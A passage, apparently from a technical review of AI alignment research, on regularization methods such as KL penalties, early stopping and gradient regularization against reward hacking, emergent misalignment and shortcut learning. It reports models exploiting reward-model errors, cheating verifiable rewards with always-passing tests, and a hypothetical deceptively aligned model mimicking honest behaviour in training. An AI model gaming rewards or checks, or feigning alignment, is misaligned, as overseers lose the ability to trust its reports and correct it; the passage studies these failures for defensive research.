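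The two-weight model has the same weakness. If it starts at w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0, gradient descent moves it only to w₁ = 0.92 and w₂ = 0.04, so it still relies almost entirely on the coin. But if the loss includes even a tiny L2 penalty, enough further training will bring the weights close to 0.2 and 0.4, where they would have ended without that starting point. A favorable starting point lasts only if nothing in later training favors a different solution. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) avoids this problem by fitting an explicit prior to human judgments and using it whenever the system compares rules.

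### Learning from descriptions and programs

The most detailed of these experiments is in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022). Their agents played a game on 4 × 4 boards of red and white tiles. An agent started with one red tile showing and uncovered the others one at a time. It gained a point for each red tile, lost one for each white tile and got 5 points for the last red one. To do well, it had to guess the rest of the pattern from the tiles already uncovered.

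The researchers used two sets of boards. To make the first, they showed a person a board with one tile covered and asked which color would make the board follow a very simple rule. They filled in the answer, covered a different tile and passed the board to the next person. After many rounds, the boards reflected the patterns that people expect. To make the second set, they replaced the people with a neural network that had learned to predict covered tiles in the human boards with over 99% accuracy. Its boards therefore had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles. Someone who guesses by recognizing shapes should do better on the human boards than on the machine-made ones, while someone who relies on local statistics might not.

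People did better on the human boards, while an ordinary agent did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained only on human boards. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) had found a similar reversal with a different set of structured tasks.

Kumar and colleagues then gave other agents a second task, predicting a description of the hidden board. They added the prediction error to the training loss and left the boards and rewards unchanged. Some agents had to predict descriptions that people had written. A full top row and a full bottom row share no red tiles, but a person might call both a horizontal line, so learning to predict such descriptions should lead an agent to represent the two boards similarly. Other agents had to predict a list of the row and column of every red tile.

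The researchers also used programs that draw the board by moving a pen. A system called DreamCoder wrote these programs, with a neural network guiding its search, and the agents had to predict that network's internal state. One version of DreamCoder had only basic commands, such as moving and turning, while the other could also save frequently used sequences as new commands. A final group of agents had to predict the board itself. The table shows which boards each kind of player did better on, and the probability (p) of a difference at least that large arising by chance.

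| Player | Better on | p |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human boards | under 0.0001 |
| Ordinary agent | Machine-made boards | under 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting the board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Agent predicting lists of tiles | Machine-made boards | 0.0016 |
| Agent predicting human descriptions | Human boards | under 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting programs, basic commands only | No clear difference | 0.11 |
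| Agent predicting programs, saved commands allowed | Human boards | under 0.0001 |

Compared with the ordinary agent, the agent that predicted human descriptions did better on human boards and worse on machine-made ones (p = 0.021). Predicting the descriptions had therefore changed the agent's bias instead of making it better at everything. The researchers also had agents predict the internal state of a network that had learned only to fill in covered tiles. This improved performance on both kinds of board without favoring the human ones.

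The researchers think abstraction made the difference. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save new commands. Their result is relevant to description length because the shortest pattern depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a board has exactly four red tiles, and an agent has uncovered three of them in the top row. If a code lists each red tile's position in 4 bits, every board takes 16 bits, and each of the 13 covered tiles is equally likely to be the fourth red one. Now suppose the code also has a word for lines, with one bit to mark whether the board is a line and 3 more to pick out one of the eight rows and columns. The full row then takes 4 bits, and each of the 12 alternatives takes 17. If every extra bit halves a board's probability, the chance that the last red tile completes the row rises from 1 in 13 to 99.9%. A penalty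 on description length might favor the intended objective for the same reason, if designers could measure length in a vocabulary that has a short word for that objective.

Comparisons among the agents with a second task are more reliable than comparisons with the ordinary agent, which used different training settings. The researchers trained each kind of agent 15 times. However, every agent had the same goal of uncovering red tiles. The second task changed how agents guessed where those tiles were, which is closer to a belief about the world than to an objective. It is also unclear how well the method would work beyond tiny grids, and collecting enough human descriptions for larger tasks could become very expensive.

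*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes a test that looks more like CoinRun. In some of its tasks, several features each perfectly predicted reward in training, and the researchers separated them in testing. Agents that also learned to predict explanations in words generalized better, and the explanations could influence how they behaved in those tests. But an explanation that mentions the coin and not the right end of the level adds information about the goal that the reward doesn't provide. The agents may have followed the intended feature because the explanations named it, even if their concepts had not become more human-like.

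### Representing a concept and pursuing it

Human judgments may contain the shortcut that designers want to avoid. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that human-like networks may reflect or amplify social biases. For example, people who associate blond hair with women could pass on, through their similarity judgments, the same shortcut found in the CelebA photographs. Someone who had played only CoinRun's training levels might also run right without looking for the coin. In fields such as protein folding, human representations may not help.

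A more basic objection is that a system can represent a human concept without caring about it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call a shared representation of the world a "precursor" to expressing common values, a weaker claim than saying it produces them. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, trained agents to choose among actions described in text, with rewards that reflected human judgments on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. Agents with more human-like representations generalized better and explored more safely while learning, but the values came from the rewards.

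Suppose an agent represents forging a signature and lying about one's age as 90% similar, and predicts rewards in proportion to similarity. If forging a signature earns a reward of −1, the agent will expect −0.9 for lying about its age, and if forging earns +1, it will expect +0.9. The same human-like concept of dishonesty helps the agent learn to avoid dishonesty in the first case and to seek it in the second.

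A network can represent something without pursuing it. The maze network, for example, tracked the position of the cheese even though the mouse often went to the corner. A deceptively aligned model would be a starker example, because it would need an accurate concept of what its designers want to behave as if it shared their goal. Human-like concepts might give a network a simple way to specify the intended objective, but also any other goal that people have a word for, including getting a high rating.

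## KL penalties that anchor a model to its starting point

Designers can also start from a model that already behaves acceptably and discourage changes to it during training. This suits language models because, before reinforcement learning, they have already been trained to imitate a lot of human text and usually some examples of good answers. The reference model for a KL penalty is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

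### What the penalty favors

Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the response y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model does. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average, over the trained model's responses, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The best policy (set of response probabilities) is

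π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the first expression cancels π_ref and leaves β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when π equals π*.

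Suppose the reference model does a task as intended 99% of the time and uses a hack the other 1%. The intended behavior earns a reward of 1, while the hack exploits an error to earn 2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(1/β). The hack's share rises to only 2.7% at β = 1, but to 99.6% at β = 0.1. The two behaviors are equally common when β is about 0.22.

If both behaviors earn the same reward, the hack stays at 1% for any β. The KL penalty then preserves the reference model's tendencies, good or bad. If the reference model hacked 99% of the time, the trained model would too.

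The penalty is most effective against behaviors that the reference model almost never shows. If the reference model used the hack once in a million responses, the hack would make up only 2.2% of the trained model's responses at β = 0.1. But a correct answer that the reference model gives once in a million times, and that earns 1 more reward than its usual answer, would also stay at 2.2%. The penalty reduces capability mainly by suppressing rare correct answers like this.

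The KL penalty compares a model's outputs with the reference model's only on training inputs. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right take nearly the same actions, so their KL divergences from any reference model are nearly the same. The same is true of an honest model and a deceptively aligned one that copies its behavior during training. The penalty can preserve a good goal that the reference model already has by reducing how much training changes the model, but it can't favor a good goal over others that produce the same outputs on training inputs.

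### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the trained model approximates the posterior. This prior is over responses to a prompt, whereas a penalty on weights or description length implies a prior over whole solutions. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the penalty would amount to an entropy bonus.

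Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the response with the highest reward. Suppose one joke has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.99. An unpenalized model would do best by always telling the first joke. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, training makes that joke only about 11% more likely, relative to each of the others, than it was at the start. Korbak and colleagues call the narrowing to a single response "distribution collapse" and point out that it doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, they argue, nobody would want a language model that could produce only one text.

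Proponents of the Bayesian view concede that it gives little guidance on how to choose β. It also describes the optimum, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given divergence from its starting point.

### How far a model can safely move

The main evidence for that comparison comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of responses labeled by the large model. They then trained language models to score well on a proxy and tracked both the proxy and true rewards.

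The true reward first rose with the KL divergence and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence, two simple formulas fit the true reward:

- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning
- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest

For best-of-n, the divergence is at most about ln n − 1 + 1/n. Suppose, with invented constants, that a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, reached by choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 22,000 raises the divergence to 9 nats and lowers the true reward to 0.75.

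The model must have found responses that the proxy systematically overrated, because random errors alone would not cause this fall in the true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real, so the true reward would never go down.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given divergence from the starting model, a penalized model had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one but no measurable gain in true reward. The penalty only made the model stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. The penalty can still help designers who would otherwise train for too long. For example, when Miao and colleagues added one to an ordinary reward model, InfoRM's lead over it narrowed.

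A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change to a model can alter its behavior substantially, while some large changes affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward it approximates. In their experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for similar gains, so the same KL limit allows different amounts of optimization under different methods.

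A tight KL limit may favor shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Writing longer answers may be one of the easiest ways to look better without changing much else.

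More recent work estimates how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model, in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With a million comparisons and p = 0.01, increasing the budget beyond 9.9 nats can't raise the limit on the gain. With a hundred times as much data, this threshold rises only to 14.5 nats, and the limit on the gain rises by 21%. Designers should therefore increase the budget only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

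Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. This result helps designers choose how far a model should move from the reference model, but the direction it moves still depends on the reward.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

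A KL penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than the reference model.

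Suppose the reference model gives a worthless response with a reward of 1,000 once in a million times. If the trained model gives that response 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10, and its divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 nats. Suppose the reference model also gives a response with a reward of a million once in a trillion times. The trained model can also gain about 10 by giving that response 0.001% of the time, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the pattern continues, the trained model can get the same gain with arbitrarily little divergence, while nearly all of its responses stay the same. If rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response with a reward of 1,000 would be so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

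Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can make the best policy as useful as designers want, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The rewards appeared light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for high-scoring texts also found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Training might also fail to find the low-divergence policies in the paper's proof, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out. The result is best read as a warning about future reward sources. The paper notes that it also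 implies the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

A single unusual choice can lead an agent that acts over many steps into very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose comparing the trained and starting policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

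Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At the first step, the reference policy turns left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, and each turn leads to a different room where the agent stays. A new policy always turns right but otherwise acts as the reference policy would. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 4.6 nats at the first step and zero afterward, an average of 0.0046 per step. But the new policy spends nearly all its time in a room that the reference policy rarely enters, so the divergence between the states they visit is about 4.6 nats.

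Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of π²/π_ref over all outcomes, minus 1. It rises much faster than KL when a rare outcome becomes common, and is about 99 in the two-room example. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100 for both overrated responses, so the trick fails because moving to the rarer one doesn't reduce the penalty. The trick would work again with an even heavier tail.

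Designers usually choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward in ordinary behavior. In traffic control, for example, higher average speed normally means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

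Penalizing differences in visited states led to a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions in every setting tested, which included traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some settings, it was hard to find any strength of the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement. Penalizing state differences requires an extra network to estimate them. Gradient regularization, which favors solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the weights, is an alternative approach to reward hacking.

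### Anchoring against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on examples raises a similar problem, since a model may learn more from them than its designers want. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared five ways to stop narrow training from making a model broadly harmful. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked the models general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They also measured how well the models had learned the narrow behavior, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its models to learn what customers' data teach.

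- The KL penalty compared the model's predictions on the training data with those of the original model.
- A feature-distance penalty did the same for the model's internal activity at every fifth layer.
- Preventive steering used an "evil" persona vector as the added direction. The researchers computed it by subtracting the model's average activity under a helpful system prompt from its activity under an evil one.
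- Inoculation prompting told the model during training that it was an evil assistant.
- Interleaving mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, equal to 5% of the training data. An improved version selected conversations that misaligned models found much harder to predict than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on legal advice. The methods should preserve the narrow behavior, which is giving harmful answers to legal questions.

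| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29% | 22.67% | 22.73% |
| KL penalty | 2.21% | 2.25% | 8.73% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.75% | 19.92% | 22.03% |
| Persona vector | 1.00% | 5.67% | 3.93% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 13.63% | 18.07% |
| Random interleaving | 2.33% | 19.97% | 21.20% |
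| Selected interleaving | 0.79% | 15.02% | 21.73% |

The KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by between 90% and 93% on all four data sets, but it also cut the narrow behavior by more than half on three of them, so part of the reduction came from the model learning less overall. The trade-off depended on the data. A penalty about a third as strong still removed 87% of the emergent misalignment on insecure code and left the narrow behavior almost intact, but it removed only 27% of the emergent misalignment on legal advice.

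Selected interleaving gave the best overall results. It reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 94% on the smaller model and kept the narrow behavior at about its usual level. On the larger model, the method needed more than 5% extra data to match that reduction. The persona vector reduced misalignment slightly more, by 97%, but often interfered with the narrow behavior. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, perhaps because even a strength of 1 was too weak.

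In tests on harmless tasks, the KL penalty impaired capabilities in a more specific way. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic with redefined operators. If + and × swap meanings, for instance, 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

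The penalty didn't hurt question answering in Faroese either, where the model scored 44.55% with it and 41.60% without it. The original model had also scored zero on this task, so a starting score of zero doesn't predict failure. The difference is probably that the altered arithmetic contradicts answers the model was already confident in, while Faroese mostly requires new knowledge. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they leave open how often the penalty would obstruct real tasks.

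Nearly all these scores come from single runs. A repeat of the KL experiment on legal advice gave 2.96% misaligned answers instead of 2.21%, so small differences between methods mean little. *In-Training Defenses* cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a little further training without the KL penalty is enough for misalignment to spread. This suggests that the penalty suppresses the unwanted behavior but doesn't remove the model's tendency to learn it.

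Emergent misalignment may be less stable than it appears from such percentages. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to cure it almost at once, largely because response lengths differed. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make realigned models misaligned again.

### Relaxing the penalty during training

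A KL penalty that ends before training does might keep its benefit while doing less harm to the model's capabilities. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. Their method, liminal training, keeps the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then lowers it steadily to zero.

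In one experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems in French. The researchers wanted the student to learn the mathematics but still answer English questions in English. They tried several schedules with the same maximum strength:

| KL penalty | Answers in French, average over training | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
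| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full for the first pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty kept the student's answers in English and preserved most of the gain in mathematics. The penalty was on only for the first pass, so this is close to a test of removing a penalty and continuing to train on the same data. The student saw the French solutions twice more without the penalty and still rarely answered in French. The comparison with a late penalty is somewhat unfair, because the French figures are averaged over all of training and so include the two passes before the late penalty began. But the late penalty also led to much lower accuracy in mathematics.

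Liminal training also weakened the transfer of a preference for an animal. When students learned from a teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems, ordinary training raised their probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points. Liminal training reduced this increase to 0.85 points, while the average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Stopping training when the loss leveled off did not prevent the transfer.

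These results seem to conflict with the report that misalignment spreads soon after a KL penalty ends, but that may be because the traits differ. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer misalignment between models, so they could not test whether an early penalty would prevent it. They used three random seeds and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and did not identify why early training matters so much.

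### Preserving good and bad traits alike

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how learning mathematics or programming changes a model in 15 other respects, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised scores about as often as it lowered them. For two models of about 3 billion parameters, the average change was 4.68 percentage points without a KL penalty, 3.80 points with β = 0.1 and 2.29 points with β = 0.5.

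The penalty pulled scores back toward the original model's, whether training had improved or worsened them. This would suit a designer who was satisfied with the original model, but not one who hoped training would also make the model more truthful. Stopping training early was unlikely to fully replace the penalty, because much of the change had already happened by the time the model had learned its task.

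### Rewards that a program can check

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code. One reason to drop it is that the reward doesn't come from a network whose scores become less accurate on unfamiliar text. The model may also need to move far from its starting point to learn new ways of reasoning. One reason to keep it is that programs can have loopholes too, as in the experiment by Ward and colleagues where the model learned to return a test that always passes. Training can also change traits that the program doesn't check.

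Suppose a reference model solves a problem correctly 20% of the time, fails 79% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, and that correct solutions and cheating both earn a reward of 1, while failures earn 0. At the optimum with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, failures almost disappear, but correct solutions remain 20 times as common as cheating, so the model cheats about 4.8% of the time. Without the penalty, any mix of correct solutions and cheating earns full reward, so a model that always cheats is also optimal.

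The penalty protects less against cheating on hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem correctly only 0.1% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the penalized optimum preserves that 10-to-1 ratio of cheating to correct solutions. With a small β, the model would cheat about 91% of the time.

The available experiments measure the penalty's drawbacks better than its benefits. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* leaves the penalty out of its standard setup for training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. In that setup, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the penalty added, accuracy was 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1, which is below the accuracy before training. Each figure is an average over three seeds. An evil persona vector did far more damage in this setting, and the stronger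 of the two versions tested reduced accuracy to 38.3%.

Elcock and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed their models' other traits by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for fine-tuning on examples. They describe their reinforcement learning as anchored by a KL penalty, which may be part of the reason the changes were small. They did not report a version without the penalty, so their results don't show whether such training needs an anchor.

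## Early stopping and penalties on sharp solutions

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a model, and designers can get a similar effect by ending training sooner. With early stopping, the finished network contains mostly what it learned first. This favors the intended objective if the network learns the intended behavior before the unwanted one.

### What a network learns first

In a linear model with a squared-error loss, gradient descent makes progress along several directions (fixed combinations of weights) at different rates. Starting from zero, a direction with rate h has covered this fraction of the distance to its final value by time t:

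1 − exp(−ht)

Strong and common signals have high rates. Suppose one feature has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.1. At time 2, the network has learned 86% of the fast feature and 18% of the slow one. At time 30, it has learned nearly all of the fast feature and 95% of the slow one.

Stopping at time 2 leaves a network that has learned most of the fast feature and little of the slow one. This is a problem if the fast feature is a shortcut and the slow one is what the designers want, but it helps if the fast feature is the intended behavior and the slow one is a way to exploit the reward. In the second case, the best time to stop depends on how harmful the exploit is. If the exploit does as much harm as the intended behavior does good, the net benefit peaks at about time 2.6. If it does five times as much harm, the net benefit peaks at about time 0.8, when the network has learned only 54%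 of the intended behavior.

An L2 penalty has a similar effect in this model. With λ = 0.25, the weight in the fast direction settles at 67% of its unpenalized value, and the weight in the slow direction settles at 17%. Early stopping also limits the slow direction more than the fast one, but its effect fades if training resumes, while the L2 penalty's effect lasts as long as the penalty is applied.

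Early stopping can't change the balance between two goals if their weights stay in a fixed ratio throughout training. In the two-weight model of CoinRun, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along a straight line, so the weight on the right end is twice the weight on the coin at every step. Stopping early makes the predictions smaller but doesn't change this ratio.

### When the shortcut comes first

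*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that early stopping could make image classifiers depend more on a shortcut. Its Waterbirds data set consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The paper also used the CelebA photographs and MultiNLI, a language task where negation words are a shortcut.

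They trained networks to minimize either the average loss or the highest loss of any group. The second method, group DRO, requires a group label for every training example. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

| Data set | Average loss, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
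| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

When trained on average loss, the Waterbirds network learned the background first. At the early stopping point, it correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images. Average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%, so a designer watching it would have noticed little. Group DRO gave the images that contradict the background shortcut enough influence that the network had to handle them early, and stopping then kept it from merely memorizing them. As with strong L2 penalties, early stopping helped only when the loss already emphasized such images.

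In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether early stopping changes which features a network learns or only how it uses them. They kept a trained network's earlier layers fixed and retrained the last layer on data in which every group was equally common. Retraining the last layer would not have helped much if the earlier layers had failed to learn the intended feature.

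With group DRO on CelebA, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 90.6%. Retraining the last layer brought it to 90.4% without early stopping and 91.1% with it, so the fully trained network had already learned the intended feature. The same retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks on Waterbirds from 68.9% to 91.1%. On all six data sets, five or fewer passes through the training data were enough for nearly the best result after retraining, and longer ordinary training generally did no harm. Early stopping mostly changed how the last layer weighted features that the network would have learned anyway, and more training could presumably shift those weights back.

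### When the unwanted behavior comes later

Early stopping is more promising when a model does what its designers want before it learns to copy their mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with models from the GPT-4 family by training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stood in for humans supervising a system more capable than themselves.

The researchers measured how much the student recovered of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. When the student was much stronger than the weak model, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. It couldn't have been memorizing repeated examples, so it was apparently learning the weak model's errors.

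Stopping training at a point chosen with correct labels recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end in a reward-modeling task, and about 15 points more in language tasks. The researchers call this cheating, because designers who needed a weak supervisor wouldn't have the correct labels. In the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with weak labels instead recovered about 10 points less than choosing it with correct labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

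Emergent misalignment can also appear late in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code. Only two became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one. For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint whose answers to general prompts were not significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. These checkpoints had learned 93% of the coding task on average, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two. In medical fine-tuning, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

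The safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so designers can't reuse a step count even for the same model. When the researchers gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B adversarial prompts, it behaved like the fully trained version, so training had apparently already changed the model in a way that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. An early-stopped DeepSeek model did better, degrading about as much as its copy trained on secure code.

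Early stopping is less useful when a model learns an unwanted trait at the same time as the task, as in the subliminal learning experiments by Yanagisawa and colleagues.

### Knowing when to stop

Designers who can't measure the true reward might still be able to bound how much their proxy reward differs from it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used such a bound to derive a stopping rule. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of policies. The rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

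Training first moves the policy directly toward higher proxy reward. Eventually it reaches a boundary, because an action can't have a negative frequency, for example. It then has to turn and move along the boundary, where the proxy reward rises more slowly and the true reward may fall. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy reward vector)

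Suppose θ is 30° and the proxy reward vector has a length of 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If the boundary turns the policy 50° away from the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises by cos 50°, or 0.64, per unit of distance. The true reward's direction is at most 50° + 30° = 80° from the direction of movement, so the true reward is still rising and training can continue. If the next boundary turns the policy 70° away, the proxy reward rises by 0.34 per unit of distance, which is below the threshold. The true reward's direction could then be 100° from the direction of movement, so further training could reduce the true reward, and the rule ends training.

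Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small environments. They varied how strongly each policy optimized its proxy, from random behavior to the optimum, rather than how long it trained. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic by design, since it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall.

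To estimate θ, designers could ask experts to judge some of the agent's behavior, or reason from the amount of data behind a learned reward. If their estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each state, which is noisy and takes a lot of computation in large environments. Even perfect estimates would not make the rule useful in CoinRun, because the training reward there is correct, so θ is zero and the rule never stops training early.

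A more practical option is to evaluate the model regularly on something other than its reward. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping training after two consecutive declines in a held-out evaluation and keeping the best saved version. If evaluations happen after every 15% of planned training and quality peaks 60% of the way through, the rule would stop training at 90% and return the version from 60%.

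In the simulation, this rule caught 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7%, because the loss leveled off at similar points in both kinds of run. A fixed stopping point caught every run with hacking but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones.

However, the researchers did not train any language models. They simulated the evaluation scores with noisy curves that fell whenever hacking set in. A real evaluation might miss the same flaws as the reward, in which case its scores would keep rising. To stop an agent from learning to run to the right in CoinRun, for instance, an evaluation would have to include levels where the coin has been moved.

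### Flat and sharp solutions

Designers can also try to steer training away from exploits without ending it early. One approach favors flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, over sharp ones, where such changes raise it steeply. Since the 1990s, researchers have associated flat solutions with better accuracy on new data.

Suppose the loss is w² near a flat solution and 100w² near a sharp one, where w is the distance from the lowest point. At a distance of 0.1, the gradients are 0.2 and 20. Gradient regularization adds a penalty proportional to the squared gradient, which is 0.04 for the flat solution and 400 for the sharp one. The gradient is zero at both lowest points, but the penalty can still favor the flat solution because training moves in noisy steps and is rarely exactly at the lowest point.

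Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this penalty should keep a model where its reward is accurate. Their argument has three steps:

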